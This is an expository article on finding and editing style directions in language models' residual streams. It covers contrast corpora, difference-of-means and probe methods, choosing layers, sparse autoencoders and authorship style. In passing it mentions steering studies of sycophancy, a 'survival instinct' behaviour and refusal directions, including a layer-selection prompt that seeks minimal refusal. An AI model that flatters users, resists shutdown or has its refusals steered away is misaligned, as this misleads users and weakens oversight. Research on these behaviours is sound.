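# Style directions in the residual streams of language models: finding them, editing them and what they show about imitating human writing

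## What a direction in the residual stream is, and what counts as style

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and it writes by choosing one piece after another. Most current models are transformers, which are networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. Their working state is a long list of numbers for each piece of text. A style direction is a direction in the space of those lists. Moving the state along it changes how the model writes (how formally, how ornately, how much like a chat assistant) more than it changes what the text says. Researchers find style directions by comparing the states that differently written texts produce, and they test them by editing the state while the model is writing. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It also bears on how well models can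 imitate human prose, since an edit may bring out a way of writing that a model seldom uses on its own.

### From tokens to logits

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The layers then revise these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text (never from later ones), and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each computes something and adds the result. In the notation of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the state $x^l$ that enters layer $l$ becomes

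$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

A token's state at any depth is the sum of its original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A change made in a middle layer can therefore still affect the word the model outputs.

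To predict the next token, the model takes the state at the last position after the last layer, normalises (rescales) it, and multiplies it by a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors are the columns of the unembedding matrix, and each product is that token's score, or logit (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "logit lens", which applies the same conversion to a state from a middle layer to get a provisional guess at the next token.

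### Directions, components and subspaces

Real residual streams have between several hundred and tens of thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the state is $h = (2, 1)$ and the direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length one. Their dot product multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results: $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. This is the component of the state along the direction, or how far the state extends that way. Multiplying $v$ by this component gives the part of the state that lies along the direction, $(1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting that part from $h$ leaves a remainder at right angles to the direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$. One can change the part along the direction without changing the remainder.

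Because a logit is a dot product, each component of the final state contributes to it separately. Suppose $v$ stands for formality, and the stored vectors for "commence" and "start" have dot products with $v$ of 0.5 and −0.5. A state whose component along $v$ is 2 then adds 1 to the logit of "commence" and subtracts 1 from that of "start", which makes "commence" about seven times as probable relative to "start" as it would otherwise be. This calculation works only for the final state, and only if we ignore normalisation. A change in a middle layer passes through all the later attention and feed-forward blocks, which are not linear, so the only way to learn its effect is to run the model.

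Researchers look for directions rather than single coordinates because a coordinate, such as the 1,203rd number in the list, need not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Very many features can also have their own directions with little interference, because two directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

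A subspace is the set of points you can reach by combining several directions. On the floor of a room, one arrow gives you a line, and adding a second arrow that is not on the same line gives you the whole floor. Any point in the room can be projected onto the floor, which means taking the spot directly below it. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, found that GPT-2 uses a three-dimensional subspace.

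### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meanings might be directions owes much to word vectors. In 2013 researchers noticed that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Such patterns turned out to be inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

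The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to the states inside a network: the network represents features of its input as directions. The hypothesis is false if it covers all features. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, which Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite as a case where no single direction suffices. Lee and colleagues object that a version covering only some features could never be refuted, since a defender could always reply that a counterexample was not one of those features. They propose limiting the claim to one feature, at one layer of one model, on one body of text. "The formality direction" is shorthand for something that narrow, and finding it in one model is at most a reason to look for a similar direction in another.

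Even a claim that narrow can mean different things: that one can read the feature from the state along a direction, that changing the state along the direction changes what the model does, or that nothing else in the model carries the feature. People easily mistake one of these claims for another, but each requires different evidence.

The usual tool for reading is a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on recorded states. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small transformer trained on Othello moves. Probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The information was in linear form, but organized by whose piece it was rather than by color. The same could easily happen with style, since "formal" and "ornate" are human labels that need not match the distinctions a model draws.

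A model may not use a feature that a probe can read from its states. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes on the models' states separated the human texts from the AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Yao and colleagues note that a vector for reading a feature and a vector for changing it are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as the same sort of list. Stretching an axis of the space to twice its length doubles a displacement along it, but a probe's weight on that axis must halve to keep the probe's readings the same. The best vector for detecting a style is therefore not necessarily the best one for producing it.

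The best-known test case suggests that a single direction does not always carry all of a feature. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a single direction that "mostly captures" whether a text is positive or negative. Removing it eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. For a model that was right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, a loss of that size would mean falling to about 60%, which is still above chance. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but also that some information about sentiment lies elsewhere. Similarly, a successful style edit is evidence that the model uses the edited direction, but it doesn't show how much of the style lies outside it.

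### Style and content

Style is how a text says something and content is what it says, but the two are hard to separate in practice. A formal version of "The train was late and we missed the start of the play" might be "Owing to the late arrival of our train, we were unable to attend the opening of the performance." Little has changed, though "owing to" states a cause that "and" left the reader to infer, and a performance could be a concert. An ornate version might be "The train crawled in an hour late under a bruised sky, and by the time we had found our seats the play was well under way." Ornament has to describe something, and the plain sentence had too little detail, so this version adds the length of the delay and the look of the sky. A writer who favors clipped sentences and dry asides might put it as "Train late. Missed the start of the play. (We always do.)" The aside adds a claim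 about the past, but removing it would also remove much of the writer's style.

Sentiment is also hard to class as either style or content. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) treats it as a style and shifts "the taste is excellent!" to "the taste is unpleasant", which in a restaurant review changes the verdict. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) also counts sentiment and emotion as styles, along with Shakespearean English. Its sentiment edits changed the answers to open questions, such as a request to describe an artwork, but made no notable difference to questions like who painted the Mona Lisa, where the answer leaves little room for tone. It seems best to treat the distinction between style and content as one of degree, and to call a direction a style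 direction when moving along it changes a text's manner more than its message.

"Style" also covers three different targets. Attribute style is a quality that many writers share and that a label can name, such as formality, ornateness or cheerfulness. AI-like style is the recognisable manner of chat assistants. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as polished phrasing, hedging, affirming phrases and a highly regular structure. Individual authorship is the combination of features that makes one person's prose recognisable. When Laubrock had models write chat messages in the manner of particular students, the prompt supplied each student's other messages as a reference for tone, sentence length, directness, colloquialism, punctuation and spontaneity. Success with one target is weak evidence of success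 with the others, since a model can become more formal, or less like an assistant, without writing any more like a given author.

### Base models and post-trained models

AI-like style is convenient to study because it has a fairly definite origin. Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text, only to predict the next token. The resulting base model continues a news report as a news report and a forum argument as a forum argument. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The model learns to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning), and further stages adjust it towards answers that human or automatic raters prefer. Anand and colleagues note that the data for these stages favour helpful, polished and structured text, which is a much narrower range than the web.

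Many developers of open models publish both a base model and a post-trained version, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the two models continue the same opening and their continuations consistently differ in style, this suggests that post-training introduced or amplified the difference.

How deep that change goes matters for imitation. The superficial alignment hypothesis (Zhou et al., 2023) holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and a manner of responding. If that is right, the base model's wider range of ways of writing may still be present in the assistant model. Laubrock's results on how the text is represented mostly agree with the hypothesis. They also show that post-training changes more than the final layers, so "superficial" should not be taken to mean that the changes occur only near the output.

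### Where the method came from

The direct line of work starts with Subramani and colleagues in 2022. They kept the weights of the smallest GPT-2 fixed and searched for a vector that would make the model produce a particular sentence when added to its 768-dimensional state. They found such vectors for nearly every sentence they tried when they added them around the middle of the network, but vectors added at the input or just before the output did badly. They also subtracted the average vector for 100 positive sentences from the average for 100 negative ones. Adding the difference could make a sentence negative, though at some strengths it also produced repetitive nonsense about a bitter taste that was bitter.

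Each of those vectors required its own search. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* by running the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of states from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference while the model wrote, a method called activation addition. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Weddings are a topic rather than a style, but the procedure is the same.

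The difference in activations between two prompts depends a lot on incidental features of those prompts. To reduce this effect, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (later papers often cite it as Rimsky et al., 2024), averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs. Each pair used the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, so most of what was peculiar to the question cancelled out. The researchers applied the method to chat models and to behaviours such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

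In 2024, Konen and colleagues studied style itself in Alpaca-7B, whose states have 4,096 dimensions. They compared vectors found by search, as in the 2022 work, with averages of the model's states as it processes texts in a given style. The search took about 150 hours for the restaurant reviews alone, while recording the states took at most eight, and the averaged vectors affected sentiment more strongly. The same year, Arditi and colleagues linked refusal in chat models to a single direction. Anand and colleagues built on that result by looking for a single direction for AI-like style.

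## Finding a style direction: the texts to contrast, the calculation and the layer

To find a style direction, researchers run a model over two groups of texts, record its residual stream, and subtract one group's average state from the other's. They repeat this at every layer they might edit. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but choosing the texts is harder, because subtraction removes only what the two groups share. For example, if one group is formal and the other informal, but the formal texts are also longer or more often about business, the direction will partly represent length or business. Adding it to the residual stream will then change the output's length or topic as well as its formality.

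### The texts to contrast

The simplest contrast set is a corpus that somebody has already labelled. Konen and colleagues used three: 542,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp with positive or negative labels, about 5,000 Reddit comments sorted into six emotions, and 18,395 sentences of Shakespeare with modern translations. Their vector for a style $s$ at layer $l$ is the average state over texts in that style minus the average over the rest of the corpus:

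$$v_s^{l} = \bar a_s^{\,l} - \bar a_{\text{rest}}^{\,l}$$

This takes six vectors for six emotions, whereas contrasting each emotion with every other would take thirty. It also makes the vector for joy depend on which other emotions are in the corpus.

When the researchers edited the model towards positive restaurant reviews and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, it described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a dinner with a great variety of flavours. The negative reviews were also about restaurants, so the topic should have cancelled out. It may not have done so because satisfied customers write about the food, while dissatisfied ones write about the service and the bill. Taking both groups from the same source is therefore not enough. It is safer to sample them so that topics and lengths have the same distribution on both sides, or to use pairs with the same content,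 as the Shakespeare corpus does.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an unbalanced corpus can reduce the quality of steered text. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for editing model states, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The direction found from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's own direction (1 means the two point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular), so it mostly represented the topic. The edited text's score, which combines presence of the concept, relevance and fluency on a scale that goes up to 2, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the component along the topic direction raised it to 0.583. AxBench covers concepts in general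 rather than styles, so the loss may be larger or smaller for a style direction, but an unbalanced corpus should distort it in the same way.

Using the same instructions on both sides and adding a style prompt to one of them avoids the topic problem. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) ran chat models on 10,000 instructions twice, once with the bare instruction and once after a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) that asked for a style such as pessimism. The topics match exactly, but only one side has a system prompt, so the difference also includes the prompt's presence, its length and anything else it demands. The prompt for a concise style limits answers to 50 words. The one for pessimism tells the model to think that human existence is meaningless, which is an opinion rather than a way of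 writing.

A better design uses a system prompt on both sides of the contrast. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked for a behaviour in one prompt and its opposite in the other. The model answered the same question under each. In two of their three variants, they then removed the system prompts and recorded the states for the question and answer alone. They studied behaviours such as sycophancy, but the design isn't specific to them. The two answers may still differ in length and content. Cutting the longer answer fixes the difference in length, but differences in content are harder to fix.

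Prompt pairs that describe two different tasks give a worse contrast. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a professional email summarizing quarterly performance and a text to a friend about the quarter. The medium and the reader change along with the formality, and the length probably does too. Asking for the same email to the same colleague in two registers would be much cleaner. When the two sides of a pair differ only in a multiple-choice answer, the resulting direction might represent "A" versus "B" instead of the target behaviour. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) prevents this by randomising which letter goes with the target behaviour.

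Usually no label or prompt captures an individual author's style, so the vector has to come from the author's texts. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares texts that people wrote for known inputs, such as headlines for given articles, with GPT-3.5-turbo's responses to the same inputs. The method treats the model's responses as having the same content but no style, so that subtracting their activations from those of the author's texts leaves the style. But GPT-3.5-turbo has a recognisable style, so each author's vector probably includes a general difference between machine and human prose that has little to do with that author. It may also include the author's favourite subjects. For one writer of headlines about child safety, the tokens closest to the vector were a colon, "ips" (from "tips"), "for", "What" and "Need".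 The colon is surely a matter of style, but "tips for" partly reflects what this person writes about.

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses a tighter contrast. Its negative texts are paraphrases that keep the content but reverse one aspect of style, for example by being literal where the author is figurative. This controls for subject much better, but it relies on the paraphraser changing only that aspect.

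In the last kind of contrast set, a base model and its post-trained version continue the same openings. The difference between the two sets of texts should contain AI-like style, but base models also wander off topic and keep writing until they are cut off, and post-trained models usually receive their input in a chat format that marks each speaker. Leaving out the chat format and cutting all continuations to the same length helps. Running a single model over both sets also ensures that the difference comes from the texts rather than from different model weights.

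### Which tokens to read

A text of 100 tokens gives 100 states at every layer, but the calculation needs one vector per text. Attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so only the last token's state can draw on the whole text. Zhang and colleagues take this state at the end of the input and response together, while Xu and Sheng take it at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The drawback is that the last token is often a full stop or a formatting marker, and its state also reflects the model's prediction of what comes next.

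The alternative is to average. Averaging over all tokens includes the prompt, and this can bring length back in as a confound. An identical prompt has identical states on both sides, because no later token can affect it. But suppose the prompt has 30 tokens and the two answers have 70 and 170. The prompt then makes up 30% of one average and 15% of the other, and it no longer cancels. Averaging over the $T$ tokens of the answer alone avoids this:

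$$\bar a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the state at the answer's $t$-th token. *SYNC* (2026), which edits models towards particular personas, justifies this average on the ground that a whole response carries a persona and no single token does. The same seems true of most styles. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) averages in this way over an author's text on one side and the model's own answer to the same input on the other.

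Hundia and colleagues compared three ways of computing a direction, on five behaviours in three models. On a scale from 0 to 1, and with the best layer for each combination, the edited models' average score works out at about 0.95 for directions from the last prompt token, 0.89 for the averaged response and 0.71 for the last response token. The unedited models averaged about 0.35. The first two options are about level if one behaviour, survival instinct, is left out. The last response token therefore looks like a poor choice, at least for these behaviours. The last prompt token works well, but it can be used only when one can ask for the style in a prompt, which excludes authors whose style can be specified only through samples.

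The choice of which token to read can make a large difference. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found usable directions for 49.3% of 512 concepts when it always read the same formatting token, and for 78.2% when it chose the token by attention weights.

### Three ways to calculate the direction

Let $a_i^+$ be the state for the text in the target style in pair $i$, $a_i^-$ the state for its partner, and $\delta_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$. With $n$ pairs, the difference of means is

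$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i = \bar a^+ - \bar a^-$$

and dividing by its length gives a direction. The pairing makes no difference to the result, so the same formula works for unpaired corpora.

The second method trains a classifier. Logistic regression looks for a boundary between the two groups by choosing weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_j (w \cdot a_j + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

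where $j$ runs over all the texts and $y_j$ is 1 for the target style and −1 otherwise. The vector $w$ is the boundary's normal, meaning that it is perpendicular to the boundary, and $w/\lVert w \rVert$ is the style direction. The last term penalises large weights. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred texts, some boundary nearly always separates the groups perfectly, and without a penalty the weights would grow forever.

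The third method takes the first principal component of the paired differences, which is the unit vector along which they are largest overall:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\delta_i \cdot v)^2$$

Zhang and colleagues and *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) both apply it to the differences together with their negatives, so that the average is zero. Because of the squares, $v$ and $-v$ are equally good, so one has to pick the sign afterwards, for example by checking which agrees with the difference of means.

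A toy example shows how these methods can go wrong. Suppose that states have two coordinates, the first for formality and the second for topic, with positive values for work and negative ones for holidays. There are four texts:

| | Work | Holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | (3, 2) | (3, −2) |
| Informal | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |

The formal average is (3, 0), the informal average is (1, 0), and their difference is (2, 0), which is pure formality.

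Now suppose the corpus has four formal texts, three of them about work, and four informal texts, three of them about holidays. The formal average becomes (3, 1) and the informal average (1, −1), so the difference is (2, 2). Its cosine similarity with formality is only 0.71, and adding it would push the model towards work as much as towards formality. If you have topic labels, you can fix this by taking the difference within each topic and averaging the results. The work texts give (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (2, 0) and the holiday texts give the same, so the average has no topic component.

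Subtracting the component along the topic direction also works if you know that direction exactly. Estimating it from the same corpus gives (1, 4) instead of (0, 1), because the work texts are more formal on average. Removing the component along (1, 4) from (2, 2) leaves about (1.41, −0.35), which is much closer to the formality direction (cosine 0.97) but now leans slightly towards holidays.

Logistic regression does better on the unbalanced corpus. With a weak penalty it finds (1, 0), because formality separates the groups without error and topic doesn't. With a strong penalty its answer approaches the difference of means. Suppose instead that the second coordinate is noise $m$ that is also added to the first, so that a formal text has the state $(1 + m, m)$ and an informal one $(-1 + m, m)$. With enough texts, the difference of means is (2, 0). The best classifier has weights proportional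 to (1, −1), since subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. These weights are excellent for detecting formality but bad for editing it, because adding (1, −1) to a state lowers the second coordinate, which doesn't change when a text becomes formal.

The principal component has a different weakness in that it can capture topic instead of style. If the topic drifts within two pairs, their differences might be (2, 3) and (2, −3), where the first number is formality and the second is topic. The mean is (2, 0), which contains only formality. But the squared components add up to 8 for formality and 18 for topic, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which contains only topic. The method finds style only if style varies more than anything else within the pairs.

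None of the three can separate formality from topic if every formal text is about work and every informal one is about holidays.

The difference of means is the usual choice. Zhang and colleagues found that all three methods improved on the unedited model, and they kept the difference of means as their default. Hundia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark on true and false statements, which found that difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model than other probe directions. Ridge regression, a similar linear fit with a penalty on the weights, is another candidate, but only an editing test can show whether it works better for a given style.

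### Choosing the layer

The calculation gives a different direction at each layer, and these directions are not interchangeable. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that persona directions change gradually through the early layers and then turn sharply at one attention block, in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. One should therefore compute the direction from the states of the layer to be edited, or at least test it before using it at another layer.

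The most dependable way to choose a layer is to test the candidates by generating text. The researcher edits the model at each candidate layer, at several strengths, has it respond to prompts that weren't used to find the direction, and scores the responses for both style and fluency. Fluency has to be scored because an LLM judge can mistake nonsense for a target behaviour such as hallucination. For this reason, Hundia and colleagues accepted a setting only if more than 28 of 32 responses were fluent. The final evaluation uses a third set of prompts, because the best-scoring layer will have scored well partly by luck.

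Zhang and colleagues used a validation set for each task to choose the layer, and found that layers from about 15 onward worked best in Llama-2-7B-chat. Xu and Sheng had GPT-4 compare the output from different layers. However, the selection prompt they print is for finding the layer that makes the model refuse least, apparently left over from earlier work on refusal, so it is unclear how they ranked layers for style.

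Choosing the layer where a probe classifies the style best takes less compute than all this generation, but a probe may classify it almost perfectly at many layers. Konen and colleagues could tell positive from negative reviews with near-perfect accuracy from layer 3 of Alpaca-7B onward. They edited layers 18 to 20, where the classification was best and where edits had also worked in a pilot study.

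The more serious problem is that the best layer for reading may be a poor one for editing. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the two for emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images:

| Model | Layers | Best for reading | Best for editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

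Adding a direction for joy at Qwen's layer 27 (the last layer, counting from zero) raised by 0.02 the probability of joy that a separate classifier assigned to the output. Adding a random direction of the same size had the same effect.

Their explanation is that the two tasks depend on different stages of the computation. The logit lens showed the word for the target emotion entering Qwen's 50 most likely next tokens at around layer 23. By layer 27 the emotion is easy to read, but the next token is nearly fixed and no layers remain to develop the change. An edit can also come too early. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the researchers edited a single early layer, chosen for its probe accuracy, and the model's behaviour did not change. Probes at later layers showed the change disappearing within a few layers. When the researchers edited a range of layers, the change did reach the output.

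I would not take Wang and colleagues' strongest figures at face value, though.

Their 26-fold gap compares an edit at four middle layers with an edit at layer 27 alone. When each edit used a single layer, the gain in joy was 0.15 at layer 18 and 0.02 at layer 27, and the confidence interval for the layer 18 gain just includes zero. (A bigger sweep put that gain at 0.19.) Their reading curve for Qwen is also unusual, because they trained the probes on audio and images and tested them on text. In MiniCPM-o, even the four-layer edit had no clear effect on joy, so that model's best layer for editing may not mean much. Across layers, reading accuracy and editing success still correlated at 0.36 to 0.55. These results suggest that probe accuracy is a weak guide to the best layer, but they don't show that it is useless.

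Hundia and colleagues had more success with a related measure, which they call the discriminability index. It takes the components of the training states along the difference of means and asks how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the groups' mean components and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ their variances. Unlike the accuracy of a newly trained probe, this measures separation along the vector that one is going to add. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour. Trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs, and for directions from averaged responses it recovered a median of 100% of the improvement that the full search achieved. The single highest layer recovered 89%. For directions from the last response token, the single highest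 layer recovered only 33%.

These tests covered behaviours rather than styles, and the search left out the first ten layers. A high $d'$ also doesn't rule out confounds. If all the formal texts are about work, for example, the difference in topic makes the groups easier to separate. It is sensible to use $d'$ to shortlist layers and then choose among them by comparing generated text.

### Directions without chosen labels

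Everything so far requires someone to name a style, or at least to collect examples of it, before looking for its direction. A sparse autoencoder is a way to get candidate directions first and name them later. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

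Here $\hat x$ is the rebuilt state, $\sigma$ is a function whose output is never negative, and $f$ is a long list of numbers. Training favours values of $f$ that rebuild the state accurately with nearly all entries at zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the residual stream. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts in which it is most active and add its direction to the residual stream while the model writes.

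Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, used autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B that have about 16,000 features per layer, too many to read through. To choose among them, they used intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent ways the token states of a text vary. It was about 8 for scientific prose, 9 for encyclopedic text and 10.5 for fiction and opinion. They kept the features whose activity correlated most strongly with intrinsic dimension, whether positively or negatively. These correlations were moderate, roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in absolute value. They used no style labels to select the features, yet many of them turned out to affect style.

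To test a feature, they added its direction, scaled to the feature's highest observed activation, and reported the largest edit that left the text coherent. Without an edit, one prompt produced an ordinary explanation of why a classic Ford Falcon might have fuel problems. Adding one feature from layer 16 turned the text into a paper that "examines potential causes and provides a diagnostic framework". Another feature made it sound like a car forum, with the line "we're gonna get that carb working again".

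They conclude that layer 16 controls local stylistic detail, such as scientific framing or the use of population statistics, while layers 24 and 25 (the last two) set the template of the whole text. Features in these layers turned the output into a film outline with headings and character biographies, a social-media article with bold subheadings, or a BBC-style news report.

The evidence for this division is a set of examples that includes only a handful of late features, and there are exceptions. One feature in layer 16 produced outlines and bullet points, which are more than local details. Another introduced a mechanic called John with 30 years' experience, which is content. It is also surprising that such late edits work, given Wang and colleagues' results. They may work because the edit only has to produce the first heading. Once that heading is in the text, the earlier layers process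 it like any other text, and the model continues in the same format.

A feature named after the texts that activate it most may not have the effect its name suggests when it is used in an edit. The feature that produced the BBC-style reports was most active in formal, technical academic prose, so anyone who had named it from those texts would have expected the edit to produce academic writing. Features from an autoencoder therefore need the same editing tests as directions from a contrast set.

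### Checking the estimate

Hundia and colleagues used 128 pairs for each behaviour and Xu and Sheng used 10,000 instructions, but an individual author may have left only a few dozen texts. A simple way to check whether a sample is large enough is to split it randomly in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine similarity of the two directions.

To see what to expect, suppose that each paired difference is the true difference plus random noise in many dimensions, and that the noise is typically $k$ times as long as the true difference. With $n$ pairs in each half, the cosine between the halves will be about

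$$c \approx \frac{1}{1 + k^2/n}$$

If $k$ is 10, which is not extreme for texts that differ in most of their words, the directions from two halves of 64 pairs have a cosine of about 0.39. With halves of 5,000 pairs, it would be 0.98. The direction from the full sample is better than either half's, and its cosine with the true direction is about $\sqrt{2c/(1+c)}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the halves. For $c = 0.39$, this is 0.75. Such a direction might well work, but much of it is noise, which would add to the damage that a strong edit does to the text. If the cosine between the halves is still rising as the sample grows, more texts will help.

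Random halves share all the confounds of the full sample. With the unbalanced corpus in the toy example, large random halves would both give almost exactly (2, 2), which is wrong. A more informative test is to split the data by something that should not matter, such as topic, length or source, and check whether the direction stays the same.

Directions often fail this stricter test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) computed directions for character traits from descriptions, dialogues and narration, and the cosines between them were below 0.5. In Apertus-8B, one of the two models in the study, all three kinds of direction had some effect on all three kinds of prompt. The direction from the matching format had the largest average effect on each kind of prompt, though results varied widely between prompts. A style direction computed from emails may similarly work less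 well in stories.

Two directions with low agreement can still both be useful. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared vectors computed from an author's texts with vectors that a trained network predicted for the same purpose. The two kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular, but edits with either kind reproduced the style with about the same accuracy.

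## One direction or several

The methods described so far produce one direction per layer, and many studies edit only that one. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described refusal as "mediated by a single direction". Applied to a style, that phrase could mean that one direction is enough to produce the style, that the model cannot write in the style without it, or that the direction represents every feature of the style. Each claim needs its own test, and the third matters most for deciding how many directions to edit.

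### Sufficient, necessary and complete

A direction is sufficient for a style if adding it makes the model write in that style when it would otherwise write ordinary prose. It is necessary if removing it stops the model from writing in the style, even when the prompt asks for that style. It is complete if it captures every part of the style.

A direction can be both sufficient and necessary for a style without being complete, as a toy example shows. Suppose that formality has two ingredients, scholarly vocabulary and long sentences, and that the two coordinates of a state measure them. Ordinary prose is at (0, 0), and a prompt for a formal letter moves the state to (2, 2). A judge calls a text formal if the coordinates add up to 3 or more. The direction (1, 0) represents vocabulary alone. Adding three times this direction to ordinary prose gives (3, 0), which the judge calls formal, so the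 direction is sufficient. Removing it from the formal letter leaves (0, 2), which the judge no longer calls formal, so it is also necessary. But it is incomplete, because neither edit changes the length of the sentences.

The result on necessity also depends on the judge's threshold. If a total of 2 were enough, the letter would still count as formal after the removal, even though the model would be the same. A single verdict of "formal" or "not formal" can't test completeness, which requires scoring each ingredient of the style separately.

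The difference of means in this example is (2, 2), which covers both ingredients because they rise together. But suppose medical reports are at (3, 1), with many learned words in fairly short sentences, and ceremonial speeches are at (1, 3). Their average is still (2, 2), and no multiple of it reaches either kind of text. To reach them, one adds a second direction, (1, −1), for reports and subtracts it for speeches. One direction is enough only when the ingredients of a style rise and fall together.

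Removing the sentiment direction discussed earlier left the model with about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy, so that direction did not account for all of it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that refusal has a core shared across categories of request and parts specific to some categories.

### The parts of an author's style

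*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, by Tran, Bao and Carpuat, examines this question most closely for individual authors. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write the reversed paraphrases described earlier, for example by making a funny text serious or changing a first-person text to the third person. For each aspect of style, they subtracted the average state of four such rewrites from the state of the original to get a direction. GPT-4.1 then rated how much each rewrite had changed each aspect.

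| Aspect | Rewrites in which this aspect changed most | Length outside the shared direction | Style score when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 98.5% | 0.37 | 0.310 |
| Tone | 93.5% | 0.36 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 87.0% | 0.55 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 63.5% | 0.82 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 50.5% | 0.83 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 25.5% | 0.83 | 0.399 |

The style score is the cosine similarity between the style embeddings of the edited output and the target author's text. The column before it comes from the geometric analysis, which covered 15 authors. All six directions pointed roughly the same way, and the researchers took their first principal component as the shared direction. After they subtracted each direction's component along the shared one, the remainder averaged 0.627 of the direction's original length. By Pythagoras' theorem, a remainder of that size means the shared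 component is about 0.78 of the original length, which is also the cosine between the aspect's direction and the shared one. If two aspects had unrelated remainders, the cosine between their directions would be about 0.6.

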